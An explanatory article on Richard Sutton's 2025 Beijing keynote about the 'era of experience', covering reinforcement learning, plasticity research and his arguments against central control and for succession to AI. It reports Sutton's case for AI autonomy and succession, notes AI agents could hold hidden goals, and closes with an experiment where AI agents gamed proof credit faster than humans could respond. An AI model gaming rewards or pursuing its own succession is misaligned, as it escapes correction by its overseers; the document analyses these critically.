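# Richard Sutton's June 2025 Beijing keynote on the "era of experience"

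## Who Richard Sutton is and how he came to speak in Beijing

On 6 June 2025, the computer scientist Richard Sutton gave a keynote at the opening of the BAAI Conference, a large annual meeting on artificial intelligence in Beijing. Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and learns to get more reward over time. He gave versions of the same talk in several countries during 2025 and 2026. Its main claim is that AI has nearly used up what it can get from human data (the text, images, labels and ratings that people produce), and that future systems will learn from experience, the data a system gets by interacting with the world. Sutton also argues that people exaggerate the danger of AI and should accept succession, the passing of the leading role in the world from humans to AI or augmented humans.

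### The conference

BAAI is the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit research institute that also builds AI models. CGTN (2026) reported that it unveiled a "world model", a system that learns to predict how the physical world behaves, at the 2026 conference. The conference takes place every June. The organisers claimed in a promotional release, which Barchart (2026) carried, that the 2026 edition, the eighth, drew more than 10,000 people on site and over 5 million online. They also said that the speakers they have hosted include 14 winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science.

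The 2025 edition opened at the exhibition centre in Zhongguancun, Beijing's technology district. According to Beijing Daily's *BAAI Conference 2025 Opens, Yin Yong Attends and Delivers Remarks* (2025), the city's mayor, Yin Yong, promised to make Beijing a global centre for open-source sharing, and two Turing laureates, Sutton and Yoshua Bengio, gave keynotes. Bengio, a deep learning pioneer at the University of Montreal, was by then warning publicly that advanced AI could escape human control.

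Neither BAAI nor Sutton seems to have publicly explained how the invitation came about. The most likely reason is that the conference's organizers like to host Turing laureates, and Sutton had become one three months earlier.

### Sutton's career

Sutton came to AI from psychology. As an undergraduate at Stanford in the 1970s he studied the psychology of the brain but found the field resistant to change. He moved to the University of Massachusetts at Amherst for a master's and a doctorate in computer science, and worked there with Andrew Barto. "We got together and said 'This should be a field,'" he recalls in *Rich Sutton, A.M. Turing Award Winner* (2025), from the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii) in Canada. Sutton is Amii's chief scientific adviser and a professor at the University of Alberta. He and Barto published papers on reinforcement learning from the 1980s on, and in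 1998 a textbook, *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction*, which other researchers had cited nearly 80,000 times by March 2025.

That month the Association for Computing Machinery gave Barto and Sutton its Turing Award for 2024. The citation, which the laureate foundation HLF reproduces, credits them with "the conceptual and algorithmic foundations of reinforcement learning". MacPherson (2025) notes in *AI's architect* that Google funds the US$1 million prize.

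Several of Sutton's students became prominent in the field, including David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a champion at the board game Go in 2016. Silver and Sutton later wrote the essay that the keynote was based on.

Sutton has also worked outside universities. In 2023 he joined Keen Technologies, programmer John Carmack's company, and co-founded the Openmind Research Institute, a non-profit that makes all its research public. He left Keen in July 2026, a year after the Beijing talk, to start Oak Lab with the researcher Khurram Javed. According to *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026), the company aims to build an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts of power. Openmind also has a project in Beijing, which Sutton described to Jin (2026), in *重磅｜对话强化学习之父萨顿*, as a "robot kindergarten" where Openmind and a Chinese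 partner company are developing robots sturdy enough to survive months of trial and error.

The keynote drew attention partly because of Sutton's standing, but that is not a good reason to believe what he said. Sutton himself told Amii that "there are no authorities in science."

### How reinforcement learning works

In reinforcement learning, an agent is a system that pursues a goal by interacting with the world around it. At each step the agent receives an observation and chooses an action. It then receives a new observation and a reward, a single number for how well it is doing at that moment. Sutton calls this stream of observations, actions and rewards "experience". *Experience beats knowledge* (2025), the National University of Singapore's account of a lecture by Sutton, explains in plain terms that nobody tells the agent which action was right, so it has to find out by trying.

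An agent that only chased the next reward would do badly at most things. What it tries to maximise instead is the *return*, the sum of all later rewards, with distant ones counting for less:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

Here $G_t$ is the return from step $t$ onwards, each $R$ is a reward, and $\gamma$ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that the designer picks. The closer it is to 1, the more weight the agent gives to later rewards.

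Take a cleaning robot with an almost empty battery. It can sweep up a little dirt beside it, which earns a reward of 2, after which the battery dies and it earns nothing more. Or it can drive to its dock (reward 0), charge (reward 0) and then clean the whole room (reward 5). With $\gamma = 0.9$, sweeping now has a return of 2. Driving to the dock has a return of

$$0 + 0.9 \times 0 + 0.81 \times 5 = 4.05,$$

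so the robot does better to give up the 2 points. With an impatient $\gamma$ of 0.5 the second plan is worth only $0.25 \times 5 = 1.25$, and the robot should sweep. The two plans break even at a $\gamma$ of about 0.63.

This calculation assumes that the robot already knows what will happen at the dock. A real learner doesn't, and the technique most closely tied to Sutton's name deals with exactly this. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed him for a podcast in September 2025, introduced him as its inventor; his biography at NeurIPS, a large AI research conference, has the more cautious "co-developed". In *temporal-difference learning* the agent keeps an estimate $V$ of the return it can expect from each situation. After every step it compares the old estimate with a slightly better informed one, made up of the reward it just received plus the discounted estimate for the place where it has ended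 up. Then it moves the old estimate part of the way towards the new one:

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\,]$$

Here $s$ is the situation before the step, $s'$ is the situation after it, $r$ is the reward, and $\alpha$ sets how far the estimate moves.

The robot starts with every estimate at zero and an $\alpha$ of 0.5. On its first trip by way of the dock, only the estimate for being charged changes, rising from 0 to 2.5. The estimate for standing at the dock stays at zero because the estimate for being charged was still zero when the robot stood there. On the second trip the dock's estimate rises to about 1.1, and on the third the estimate for driving there rises above zero. After the fifth trip the estimate for driving to the dock reaches 2.025, just above the 2 points for sweeping. From then on the robot prefers the dock without being told to, and with more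 trips the estimate climbs towards 4.05.

For its first five trips, though, the robot has to go to the dock when sweeping still has the higher estimate, or when neither option does. Researchers call this exploration. A robot that always took the option with the highest estimate could sweep the same small patch forever.

According to his NeurIPS biography, Sutton also co-developed policy gradient methods, in which an agent directly adjusts the probabilities of its actions to increase the expected return.

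### How a large language model is trained

A large language model (LLM), such as the one behind ChatGPT, is trained differently at first. Its developers collect a huge amount of text, split it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and train the model to predict each token from the ones before it. Suppose a sentence ends in "dock" and the model gives that word a probability of 0.2. The prediction's score is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, about 1.61, and training adjusts the model to lower the score. If the model later gives "dock" a probability of 0.8, the score is about 0.22.

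The text contains the right answer at every point, but the robot only gets a number for what it did. An agent like the robot also makes its own data, because its decision to drive to the dock determines what it sees next, whereas the model's guess doesn't change the rest of the text. In September 2025, at a conference in Shanghai, Sutton described the purpose of most machine learning today as the transfer of existing knowledge, according to China Daily's *AI is entering its 'era of experience'* (2025).

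Predicting text is the first stage of training an LLM. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) describes a second stage, in which developers fine-tune the model on examples from human experts and on human preferences. In the common version of preference training, people compare pairs of answers, developers train a separate reward model to predict those judgements, and the reward model's output then serves as the reward for reinforcement learning on the LLM. More recently, labs have added reinforcement learning on tasks whose outcomes a computer can check. The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* gives an early example, OpenAI's o3, which the company trained this way on browsing and reasoning problems.

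LLMs do use reinforcement learning, so Sutton's complaint has to be narrower than that they lack it. He objects to where most of their knowledge and many of their rewards come from, and to when they learn. An LLM's training normally stops before people start to use it, whereas Sutton wants continual learning, which goes on throughout a system's use. According to NUS, he conceded in Singapore that most existing algorithms in his own field, reinforcement learning, cannot learn continually either.

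### "The Bitter Lesson"

Sutton was wary of building human knowledge into AI systems before ChatGPT existed. In a short 2019 essay, "The Bitter Lesson", he argued that seventy years of AI research had shown that general methods that can make use of more computation, namely search and learning, end up beating methods into which researchers have built their own understanding of a problem. One of his examples was IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching through enormous numbers of positions. Its win dismayed researchers who had tried to encode how people understand the game.

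The lesson is bitter because building in knowledge brings quick gains at first, and researchers find it satisfying. Then the gains level off, while computation keeps getting cheaper and the cruder method does better. Sutton was still making the argument in July 2026, when he told an audience in Shanghai that researchers should let agents discover regularities for themselves instead of building in the ones people have found (Hu, 2026, *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿*).

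The essay generalises from a handful of episodes and gives no way to predict how long built-in knowledge will stay ahead in a particular field. Its implications for LLMs are also ambiguous. LLMs improved in large part because developers trained bigger models with more computation, as the essay recommends, and many people in the industry read it as support for doing so. But those models learn from human writing, which is a form of human knowledge, so the essay can also be read as predicting that methods less dependent on such knowledge will overtake them. The keynote follows from this second reading.

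### The versions of the talk, and what survives of the Beijing one

Sutton and Silver published their essay in April 2025. In late May, Sutton gave a talk titled "The Era of Experience & The Age of Design" at Upper Bound, Amii's yearly conference in Edmonton. Amii calls the talk his first large public presentation since the Turing Award (*The Era of Experience & The Age of Design*, 2025). It put the recording online on 10 July.

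Sutton seems to have given the next two versions, in Beijing and Singapore, on the same day. NUS dates its lecture to 6 June 2025, the day of the Beijing opening, and reports close to 600 people in the room and a question session. Beijing Daily reports that Sutton gave a keynote that same morning but doesn't mention whether he was there in person. No published source resolves this. He may have spoken to Beijing by video link. The Shanghai government's *Global voices gather in Shanghai as Inclusion Conference opens* (2025) reports that he did so for the Shanghai conference in September. He may also have flown south straight after the Beijing opening, or NUS may have the date wrong.

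Beijing Daily reported that the keynote took place, but not its title or anything Sutton said. Searches in English and Chinese found no recording, transcript or summary, though BAAI may well have one. The content therefore has to be inferred from other versions of the talk, and the Singapore lecture is the best guide because the two were so close in time. In Singapore, Sutton argued for learning from experience, urged people to resist "calls for centralised control" of AI, and called AI "the inevitable next step in the development of the universe".

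Later versions of the talk have the same structure. The Shanghai talk in September covered the science, politics and philosophy of AI, according to the Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025). Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *The Future of AI* announced a talk by Sutton on 30 November with almost the same title as the Edmonton one. In *The future of AI* (2026), the abstract for a lecture at the University of California, Los Angeles, Sutton promises "three big points", one each on learning from experience, cooperation without central control, and AI as the next step in the universe's development.

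Sutton's talk changes so little between deliveries that the Beijing audience very likely heard some form of all three arguments. How much time each one got is harder to guess, because the balance seems to shift. He spoke at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, and *强化学习之父* (Jin, 2026) covers that talk almost entirely as science, with a single sentence on international cooperation. Two days later, at the same conference, he gave a more technical lecture on his design for a learning agent. In Beijing he had a short slot at an opening ceremony with the mayor present, which could have shifted the balance either way. His exact words there, and anything he added for a Chinese audience, cannot be inferred.

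## The technical argument: from human data to learning from experience

Sutton states the technical argument most fully in the essay he wrote with David Silver two months before the Beijing conference. His later talks and interviews add points missing from the essay and contradict it in a few places.

There are three separate claims here, and someone could accept any one of them and reject the other two. The first is that an AI can learn only so much by imitating people. The second is that LLMs are a dead end. This is a much stronger claim, because developers might overcome the limits of imitation by adding something to an LLM. The third is that an AI has to keep learning after its developers release it.

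### Why human data might not be enough

Silver and Sutton first argue that in mathematics, coding and science, developers have already used most of the data that could improve a strong model, or soon will. They add that progress from human data alone is "demonstrably slowing", but they give no measurements.

Even an endless supply of human text couldn't contain a theorem nobody has thought of. Human raters don't solve this, because a rater who underestimates an unfamiliar idea gives it a low score, and the model learns to stop proposing it. Silver and Sutton suggest that an AI trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical problems in terms of spirits. People got past such ideas by running experiments and looking at the results.

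This argument is convincing about mistakes that everybody shares, but less so about new knowledge in general. A model trained on the writing of millions of people could combine a result from one field with a method from another, even if no single person knew both. The essay doesn't address how far that can go, which is an empirical question.

Sutton's proposed solution is data that improves as the agent does. A chess program that plays against itself always has an opponent of its own strength, so its games get harder as it improves and it learns more from them, which doesn't happen with a fixed collection of games.

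AI companies have also responded to the shortage by generating synthetic data. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 podcast interview about Oak Lab, Sutton called this "just a big mistake". Javed argued that people still have to decide which synthetic data is good. To train a drone to navigate by echolocation, for example, an expert first has to work out what the right data looks like. The interviewer, Sonya Huang, objected that some self-driving car companies train mostly in simulation. Javed replied that engineers had to keep correcting those simulators against the real world, and that an agent should build and correct its own. His objection to synthetic data is much weaker where a computer can check the answers, as in formal mathematics.

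### What an experiential agent would be like

Silver and Sutton expect the new agents to differ from the LLMs of early 2025 in four ways. First, each would have one long stream of experience. A chatbot typically carries little or nothing from one conversation into the next, but a health assistant of the new kind could follow someone's sleep and activity for months and accept a short-term setback for a long-term gain.

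The agents would also act and observe outside conversation. They might run code, operate a telescope or control a robotic arm in a laboratory. The essay notes that this shift had already begun, with coding tools that learn from running their code and prototype agents that use a computer through its ordinary interface.

The agents' rewards would be "grounded", meaning they measure an action's results. Someone who eats a cake and reports whether it was tasty gives a grounded reward, while an expert who reads the recipe and guesses whether the cake will be good is prejudging it. Both are human opinions, so the essay isn't proposing to remove people from the process. Other grounded signals include exam results for a language tutor and tensile strength for an agent that designs materials. The essay also sketches a way for users to adjust such rewards, which matters mainly for safety.

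Finally, the agents would not have to plan in human terms. Silver and Sutton doubt that human language is the best medium for thought, and expect agents to find others. They also want each agent to have a world model that predicts the effects of its own actions. The health assistant might predict how a user's heart rate would change if it recommended a gym, then correct the model based on what happened.

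The essay argues that today's technology, with the right algorithms, is already a strong enough foundation for all this. Sutton was much less optimistic in July 2026. Constantin reports that when Sutton announced Oak Lab, he called current deep learning methods "weak and inefficient" and in need of "fundamentally new ideas". Sutton wrote the essay with a co-author, which may explain part of the difference.

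### Move 37, AlphaProof and the infant

In Beijing, Sutton probably used at least some of the examples he used elsewhere that year. In Singapore, on the same day as the Beijing keynote, he cited AlphaGo and AlphaProof and showed a video of an infant, according to NUS. In Shanghai that September, he singled out AlphaGo's "move 37", according to the Shanghai government.

AlphaGo played Move 37 in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. Strong players would hardly ever put a stone there, and some commentators took the move for a mistake, but AlphaGo went on to win. AlphaGo estimated that a human would have chosen the move about one time in 10,000, so a program that only imitated people would almost never have played it.

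But DeepMind first trained AlphaGo to imitate people by predicting the moves in human games, and only then had it improve by playing against itself. A later program, AlphaZero, used no human games and was stronger, which Sutton emphasized when he spoke to Patel. Go is unusually well suited to learning without human data, though, because a computer can simulate it perfectly and every game has a clear winner.

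AlphaProof is the more relevant example for LLMs. It writes proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step. Silver and Sutton write that it began with about a hundred thousand formal proofs by people, and that its reinforcement learning then generated a hundred million more. In 2024, AlphaProof and a second DeepMind system that handled geometry together reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. When it announced the result, DeepMind described AlphaProof as a pre-trained language model coupled with AlphaZero's learning algorithm. AlphaProof is therefore good evidence that experience can take a system beyond imitation, but it also complicates the view that a language model is the wrong place to start.

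The infant in the video crawls around a play area and examines toys. Sutton argues that nobody shows a baby which muscles to move. He told Sequoia Capital that a teacher can tell a child that the capital of France is Paris, but not how to form the word with its mouth. Patel objected that people learn a great deal by copying. He cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that nobody could work out alone how to hunt and prepare a seal in the Arctic, so each generation has to imitate its elders. Sutton agreed, but called this "a small thing on top of basic trial-and-error learning".

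He may well be right about animals, but that doesn't mean machines have to learn in the same order. Sutton himself told Sequoia Capital that he takes inspiration from babies and animals but doesn't treat them as a requirement.

### Why learning would have to continue

Sutton's main reason for continual learning is what he and Javed call the *big world hypothesis*, which holds that the world is far more complex than any agent in it, if only because it contains many other agents. No agent can store everything it will need, so it must rely on approximations and keep adjusting them to the part of the world it is in. Sutton applied this to Patel's example of a new employee, who becomes useful by learning what particular clients want and how a particular company works, knowledge that no developer could have put into a model beforehand.

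An LLM can get some of this information from its context, the text it reads before answering, which may include notes from earlier sessions. Sutton doesn't accept this as a substitute, because the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay the same. Javed gave Sequoia Capital the example of people who lose the sense of where their limbs are. At first they can't walk, but over two or three years they learn to walk by watching their feet. He wants machines that can make up for a loss that basic.

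Silver and Sutton take a looser view in a footnote to the essay, where they count adapting in context from feedback as a way of learning from experience. By that definition, an LLM with a good memory already learns continually to some extent, and the remaining dispute is over how much it can learn that way. Sutton has given reasons to expect a limit but no measurement of it.

Developers could also keep training the model after release. Javed mentioned that the coding tool Cursor does this with its autocomplete model, using large batches of data from many users. Doing this with a single stream of experience is much harder. Training on new examples can erase what a network knew before (catastrophic forgetting), and over time the network can become worse at learning anything new (loss of plasticity).

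### The experiments on loss of plasticity

Sutton's group at the University of Alberta published its main evidence on plasticity in *Nature*, in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained a neural network on thousands of small tasks in sequence. Each task was to tell two kinds of picture apart, such as cats and houses, with 1,200 images from the ImageNet collection for training and 200 for testing. The network kept its weights from one task to the next, except those in the output layer, which the researchers reset. Later tasks were no harder on average than early ones, so falling accuracy meant that the network was losing its ability to learn.

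On the early tasks, networks got up to 88% of the test images right. By the 2,000th task, they did no better than a linear network, a much simpler model without the intermediate layers of a deep network. This happened across many settings, and the published curves average 30 runs.

In another test, the researchers trained a larger network to recognise 100 kinds of object, adding five kinds at a time. At each stage, they compared it with a network trained from scratch on the same pictures. The older network had an advantage at first, but after 40 kinds it began to lose its ability to learn. By the end, its accuracy was 5% lower than the fresh network's.

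The most dramatic result was in reinforcement learning, where a simulated ant-like robot learned to walk using PPO, a standard algorithm that labs have also used to tune LLMs on human feedback. When the floor's friction changed every 2 million steps, the robot did worse after each change. Even on a floor that never changed, it improved for about 3 million steps before its performance collapsed, and after 20 million it was failing every time. A learning agent's data changes as its behavior changes, so it may need to keep learning even when its environment stays the same.

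The group did not run these tests on an LLM, because a systematic study would have required training a great many of them. In a further experiment with handwritten digits, small networks lost the most plasticity, though even the largest lost some. This result is weak evidence of how much plasticity a model with hundreds of billions of weights would lose.

### How continual backpropagation works

Backpropagation is the usual method for working out how to change each weight in a network to reduce its error. The weights start out random, and this variety gives the network many different features to build on. During training, many units (the network's artificial neurons) stop activating or become copies of each other. Continual backpropagation uses the same method but also occasionally replaces a little-used unit with a new random one.

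To find little-used units, the algorithm keeps a running score $u$ for each one:

$$u \leftarrow \eta\,u + (1-\eta)\,|h| \sum_k |w_k|$$

Here $h$ is the unit's current output, the $w_k$ are the weights that carry it to the next layer, and $\eta$, which Dohare and colleagues set to 0.99, makes the score change slowly. Suppose one unit has an output of 0.5 and outgoing weights whose sizes add up to 0.7. Its score settles at 0.35. Another unit has an output of 2, but its outgoing weights add up to only 0.04, so its score settles at 0.08. The algorithm will replace the second unit first because it has little effect on the next layer, even though it is more active.

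The new unit gets random incoming weights and zero outgoing weights, so it doesn't disturb what the network already does. A score of zero would make it the next candidate for removal, so the algorithm exempts it from removal for a while, 1,000 updates in the test with 100 kinds of object. Replacements are rare. In that test, the last layer had 512 units and a replacement rate of $10^{-5}$ per update, or about one new unit every 200 updates.

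With this change, the network in the 100-object test no longer lost plasticity, and the robot on the unchanging floor kept improving. The researchers conclude in their abstract that only methods which keep adding variety can maintain plasticity indefinitely. But on the ImageNet tasks, L2 regularization, an old technique that pulls weights towards zero and adds no randomness, also let the network keep improving for at least 5,000 tasks. It did worse there than continual backpropagation, and it wasn't enough in the 100-object test. In the robot experiments, the researchers used the two methods together because continual backpropagation alone was too sensitive to its settings.

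*An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning* (2026) adapts the method and evaluates it on robotics problems in which the agent learns from a stream of data. The networks use units whose output levels off at a maximum, so the paper rewrites the score to favour units that still have room to change. It also tests layer normalization, which rescales the signals inside a network, and describes it as an effective remedy for plasticity loss. Dohare and colleagues had found that normalization made the problem worse, though the two papers may refer to different kinds of normalization.

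None of this cures forgetting, which the *Nature* experiments were not designed to test. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that forgetting is "totally curable". He proposes giving every weight its own learned step size, so that most weights barely move when a new example arrives, combined with a steady supply of new units. He hopes to have it working "in the next couple years". Javed added that developers couldn't apply the method to an existing LLM and would have to train a new one from scratch.

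### OaK and Oak Lab

In August 2025 Sutton presented a design for a complete agent, OaK, at the Reinforcement Learning Conference in Edmonton. The name is short for "options and knowledge", where an option is a skill together with a rule for when to stop using it. An OaK agent would pick out features of its experience that seem important, make bringing about each one a subgoal, learn a skill for each subgoal, and then learn a model of where each skill leads, so that it could plan in large steps. *The Era of Experience* (Gu, 2025) gives "Drive to airport" as an example of such a step, as opposed to moving a foot one centimetre. The agent would keep doing all of this for as long as it ran, so OaK depends on continual learning that works. The blog galtay describes the talk as "informal and unpolished" and reports that Sutton named inadequate learning algorithms as the biggest bottleneck.

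Oak Lab is Sutton and Javed's attempt to build OaK, which they plan to run with a trillion weights on 20 watts. Javed conceded to Sequoia Capital that this is impossible today, since holding that many weights in memory would probably take more power. Sutton answered that if computers double in efficiency every 18 months, they will improve about a hundredfold in ten years, so a version that ran on 2,000 watts now would be good enough. Javed also expects the new approach to do worse than LLMs before it does better, which he thinks is why large companies won't try it. That is a reasonable explanation for why a promising idea might go unexplored, but it also means outsiders would learn very little from poor early results.

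Sutton gave a cautious answer when an audience member in Shanghai asked him on 19 July 2026 when the era of experience would have its "ChatGPT moment". He put the chance that people will understand intelligence at a deep level at 10% by 2030 and 50% by 2040, according to Jin (2026), in *“经验时代”的ChatGPT时刻何时到来？*. This forecast of scientific understanding is little guide to when very capable systems will arrive, because engineers might build them well before anyone understands them in Sutton's sense.

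### Could an LLM be the starting point?

The phrase "dead end" comes from Patel's title for his September 2025 interview, but Sutton had been nearly as dismissive in Singapore, where he predicted that people would come to see LLMs as a "momentary fixation". Patel argued for a middle way in which an LLM learns first from human text and then from experience. Reinforcement learning needs an occasional success to reward. A system that outputs random symbols will almost never produce a valid proof, but one that has read a lot of mathematics may get one attempt in a hundred right, and training can build on that.

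Sutton rejected this, saying that a head start has to be towards something and that an LLM has no goal by which to judge its answers right or wrong. Patel suggested that predicting the next token was a goal. Sutton replied that a real goal involves changing the world, and that a model doesn't influence tokens by predicting them.

This is a valid criticism of the first stage of training, but not of Patel's proposal. Once developers add a reward for correct proofs, there is a right answer, and what the model learned from human text becomes a head start in Sutton's sense. Sutton more or less granted this for mathematics, accepting that a system can have the goal of finding a proof. His other reason was the pattern he had described in "The Bitter Lesson". He said that human knowledge need not be a bad start in principle, but that researchers get locked into it. He admitted that he was speculating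 about the cause.

By 2026 the disagreement had narrowed. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that LLMs were "an amazing scientific breakthrough" and made up perhaps a quarter of intelligence. Javed did not object to any amount of training before release, and said the big disagreement was only about letting models learn afterwards. On that view, LLMs are incomplete but not a dead end.

### The test from mathematics

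Jin reports that on 17 July 2026 Sutton told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that current models pass on human knowledge and cannot discover knowledge independently. Four months later OpenAI released an AI-produced disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which the optimization researcher Sophie Huiberts described in "The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!" (November 2026). The conjecture held that on any high-dimensional shape with flat faces, one can get from any corner to any other along a fairly small number of edges, at most a polynomial in the number of dimensions and faces. The disproof passed Lean's checks and had not appeared in any human text.

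The implications for Sutton's argument depend partly on how OpenAI trained the system, and the proof doesn't reveal how much came from human text and how much from reinforcement learning. OpenAI probably applied reinforcement learning to a language model, as it had since its o1 model of September 2024. If so, the result fits the claim that imitation alone has a ceiling, because the system also learned through reinforcement. The result is strong evidence against the claim that LLMs are a dead end, at least in mathematics. It has no bearing on whether learning must continue after release, because a model with fixed weights could have found the disproof.

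Sutton could say the discovery wasn't independent, since people built the system and chose how to train it. But people also chose AlphaGo's game and reward, and he counts AlphaGo as a success for experience.

Sutton has a better reply, which he had already given to both Patel and Sequoia Capital. In mathematics and Go the rules are known, so a system can work out exactly where each step leads. In most of life an agent has to learn what its actions do before it can plan with that knowledge, and he told Sequoia Capital that there were "no instances" of a system doing both. He allowed that someone might find a counterexample, and his essay with Silver cites one. DeepMind's MuZero learned a model of Atari video games and planned with it. Javed immediately narrowed the claim to systems that also discover their own abstractions, as OaK is supposed to do.

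## The political argument: decentralized cooperation and succession to AI

Sutton had already argued for succession in "AI Succession", a talk he recorded for the 2023 World AI Conference in Shanghai, two years before the Beijing keynote. He urged people to prepare for the change and not to fear it. He quoted the roboticist Hans Moravec, who called intelligent machines our "mind children". Moravec thought these machines could displace humans from existence, and that humans should give them every advantage and bow out when humans could no longer contribute.

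Sutton also joined a panel at the University of Toronto that year, with Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield. According to Rifat, in *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Sutton argued that it may one day be desirable, and even necessary, to grant advanced AI agents autonomy. The 2023 talk was mainly about succession, but by 2025 Sutton was making a political argument before turning to succession.

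### Safety rules as central control

Two weeks before the Beijing conference, Sutton warned in Edmonton of "centralized control of AI". His examples were calls to pause AI development, impose safety requirements and restrict computing power. Hemmadi (2025) reports in *Sutton warns of risk of ‘centralized control of AI’* that he attributed all of these to fear and likened them to ways of controlling populations, such as speech restrictions and tariffs. NUS reports that he said in Singapore that central authorities might abuse their power and become authoritarian, or bring "a sort of sclerotic friction" into people's lives. He almost certainly said something similar in Beijing, since he made the argument both before and after.

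The worry about power is reasonable, because a government that decides who may train a large model could use that power to favour its friends or shut out its critics. But Sutton's examples differ a lot. A rule that every company must test its models for dangerous abilities leaves those companies free to pursue different goals, much as drug regulation leaves many drug companies in business. The comparison with tariffs is also weak. Unlike a tariff, which hinders a trade that both sides want, a safety rule is meant to protect people who never agreed to the trade.

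According to the Shanghai government, Sutton also said in Shanghai in September 2025 that certain organizations and people who benefit from fear of AI stoke it. Some probably do, such as large companies that can afford to comply with rules their smaller rivals can't. But AI companies also benefit when the public thinks their products are safe, so motives are a poor guide to the size of the risk.

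### Cooperation without a common purpose

Sutton's alternative is decentralized cooperation, in which agents with different goals work together for mutual benefit and nobody is in charge. In a market, for example, a baker who wants money and a customer who wants bread can trade without adopting each other's goals.

Sutton doesn't expect decentralized cooperation to happen without institutions. *外滩大会:图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿提出AI正进入“经验时代”* (李, 2025) reports that in Shanghai he called language and money human superpowers and said that markets and governments both help people cooperate and punish sabotage. He also conceded that cooperation isn't always possible, according to Xinmin (2025). So he accepts some authority, but he needs a way to distinguish institutions that punish cheating from the central control he opposes, and none of the accounts of his talks gives one.

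Sutton rejects the idea of giving all AIs a common purpose. In Shanghai he described forced "goal alignment" as a product of us-versus-them distrust that could hold back innovation. Friedrich Hayek's older argument against central planning also supports Sutton's position. Hayek argued that the knowledge needed to run an economy is scattered among millions of people, and no planner can collect it. An agent that learns from its own experience would have this kind of local knowledge, so Sutton's political views fit his scientific ones fairly well.

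Sutton gave Patel a more technical reason to doubt that one central mind would take over. Such a mind might send out copies of itself to learn about different subjects and then absorb what they found. Sutton thinks this would be dangerous, because the knowledge could contain viruses or "hidden goals" that change the central mind. This is a good reason to expect many separate AIs. It also means Sutton accepts that an AI could have hidden goals that make it dangerous to other minds.

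Sutton's objection to alignment is narrower than it seems, because alignment means making an AI pursue the goals that people intend, and different people intend different things. Two assistants can both be aligned without sharing a purpose if each does what its own user wants. Developers usually add some limits, such as a ban on helping with murder, but the baker is subject to similar limits.

In Singapore, Sutton proposed changing the world AIs live in instead of changing the AIs. He compared AIs with people, who don't cooperate if they grow up where cooperating is irrational, and said he wanted a world in which AI sees cooperation as "the natural thing to do". Whether that would work depends on when cooperation is rational for an agent much more capable than its partners.

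### When cooperation pays

In 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran a tournament in which computer programs played the prisoner's dilemma against each other repeatedly. The winner, tit-for-tat, cooperates at first and then copies the other player's last move. Henry (2026), in *Cooperation Is Emergent*, takes this as a model for a society of AIs, and notes that cooperating paid off as long as players remembered earlier rounds and expected more to come.

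In each round of Axelrod's game, both players get 3 points if they cooperate and 1 point if they both cheat. A player who cheats a cooperator gets 5, and the victim gets nothing. Suppose that a single act of cheating ends cooperation for good. With the discount factor $\gamma$ from the cleaning-robot example, cooperating forever is at least as good as cheating now if

$$\frac{3}{1-\gamma} \ge 5 + \frac{\gamma P}{1-\gamma}, \quad\text{or}\quad \gamma \ge \frac{2}{5-P}.$$

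Here $P$ is what the player gets per round after cooperation breaks down. In the ordinary game $P$ is 1, so a player with a $\gamma$ of at least 0.5 has a selfish reason to cooperate. Sutton needs this kind of result because neither player has to share the other's goals or even like the other.

One player could become so capable that it does nearly as well alone as by cooperating. If its $P$ rises to 2, it needs a $\gamma$ of about 0.67 to keep cooperating, and at 2.9 it needs about 0.95. Once $P$ reaches 3, no discount factor below 1 is enough, so the stronger player does better by cheating even if the players meet often and remember everything.

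One reply is that an AI might always have something to gain from people, even if it were better than them at everything. The AI's time is limited, so it could do what it does best and pay people to do the rest. Economists call this comparative advantage. Henry similarly argues that identical copies of an AI would still divide up work because time and attention are scarce.

But comparative advantage doesn't guarantee that people would earn enough to live on. It also assumes that the AI would rather pay for things than take them. And if an AI can copy itself cheaply, its time is no longer very scarce, and it runs short of energy and land instead, which people also need.

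How developers train an AI could also affect whether it cooperates. *Solipsistic superintelligence is unlikely to be cooperative* (2026), a paper listed by Google DeepMind, criticises the usual approach of treating the world as a fixed source of feedback, because releasing an AI changes the world and what it learned beforehand no longer fits. The paper calls for AI that cooperates with others. Sutton's agents would do better than most in this respect, since they would keep learning among other agents. But an agent can learn how others behave and still treat them badly, as con artists do.

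### Who would enforce the rules

People have often enforced rules without a central authority. Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist whom Henry also discusses, studied mountain villages in Switzerland and Japan and irrigation systems in Spain and the Philippines. Some of these communities had shared a resource for centuries under rules they made and enforced themselves. This is good evidence for Sutton's claim that cooperation can develop without central control. But the villagers were similar enough in strength that a herder who put too many cows on the pasture couldn't ignore the neighbours, whereas an AI much stronger than its enforcers might be able to ignore them.

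Decentralized cooperation might also break down too fast for people to intervene. Frontier's *AI Is Starting to Build Its Successor. Who Gets to Say Wait?* (2026) describes an experiment in which Google DeepMind researchers put a hundred AI agents into a simulated mathematics conference. One agent found a way to get credit for proofs that proved nothing, and others copied it. Some agents reported the cheating, and one sent the organisers a technical report with a fix. The contest collapsed about half an hour after the first agent found the trick, and the humans read the complaints only afterwards. The agents were somewhat willing to police each other, which helps Sutton's case, but nobody with the power to stop the cheating acted in time.

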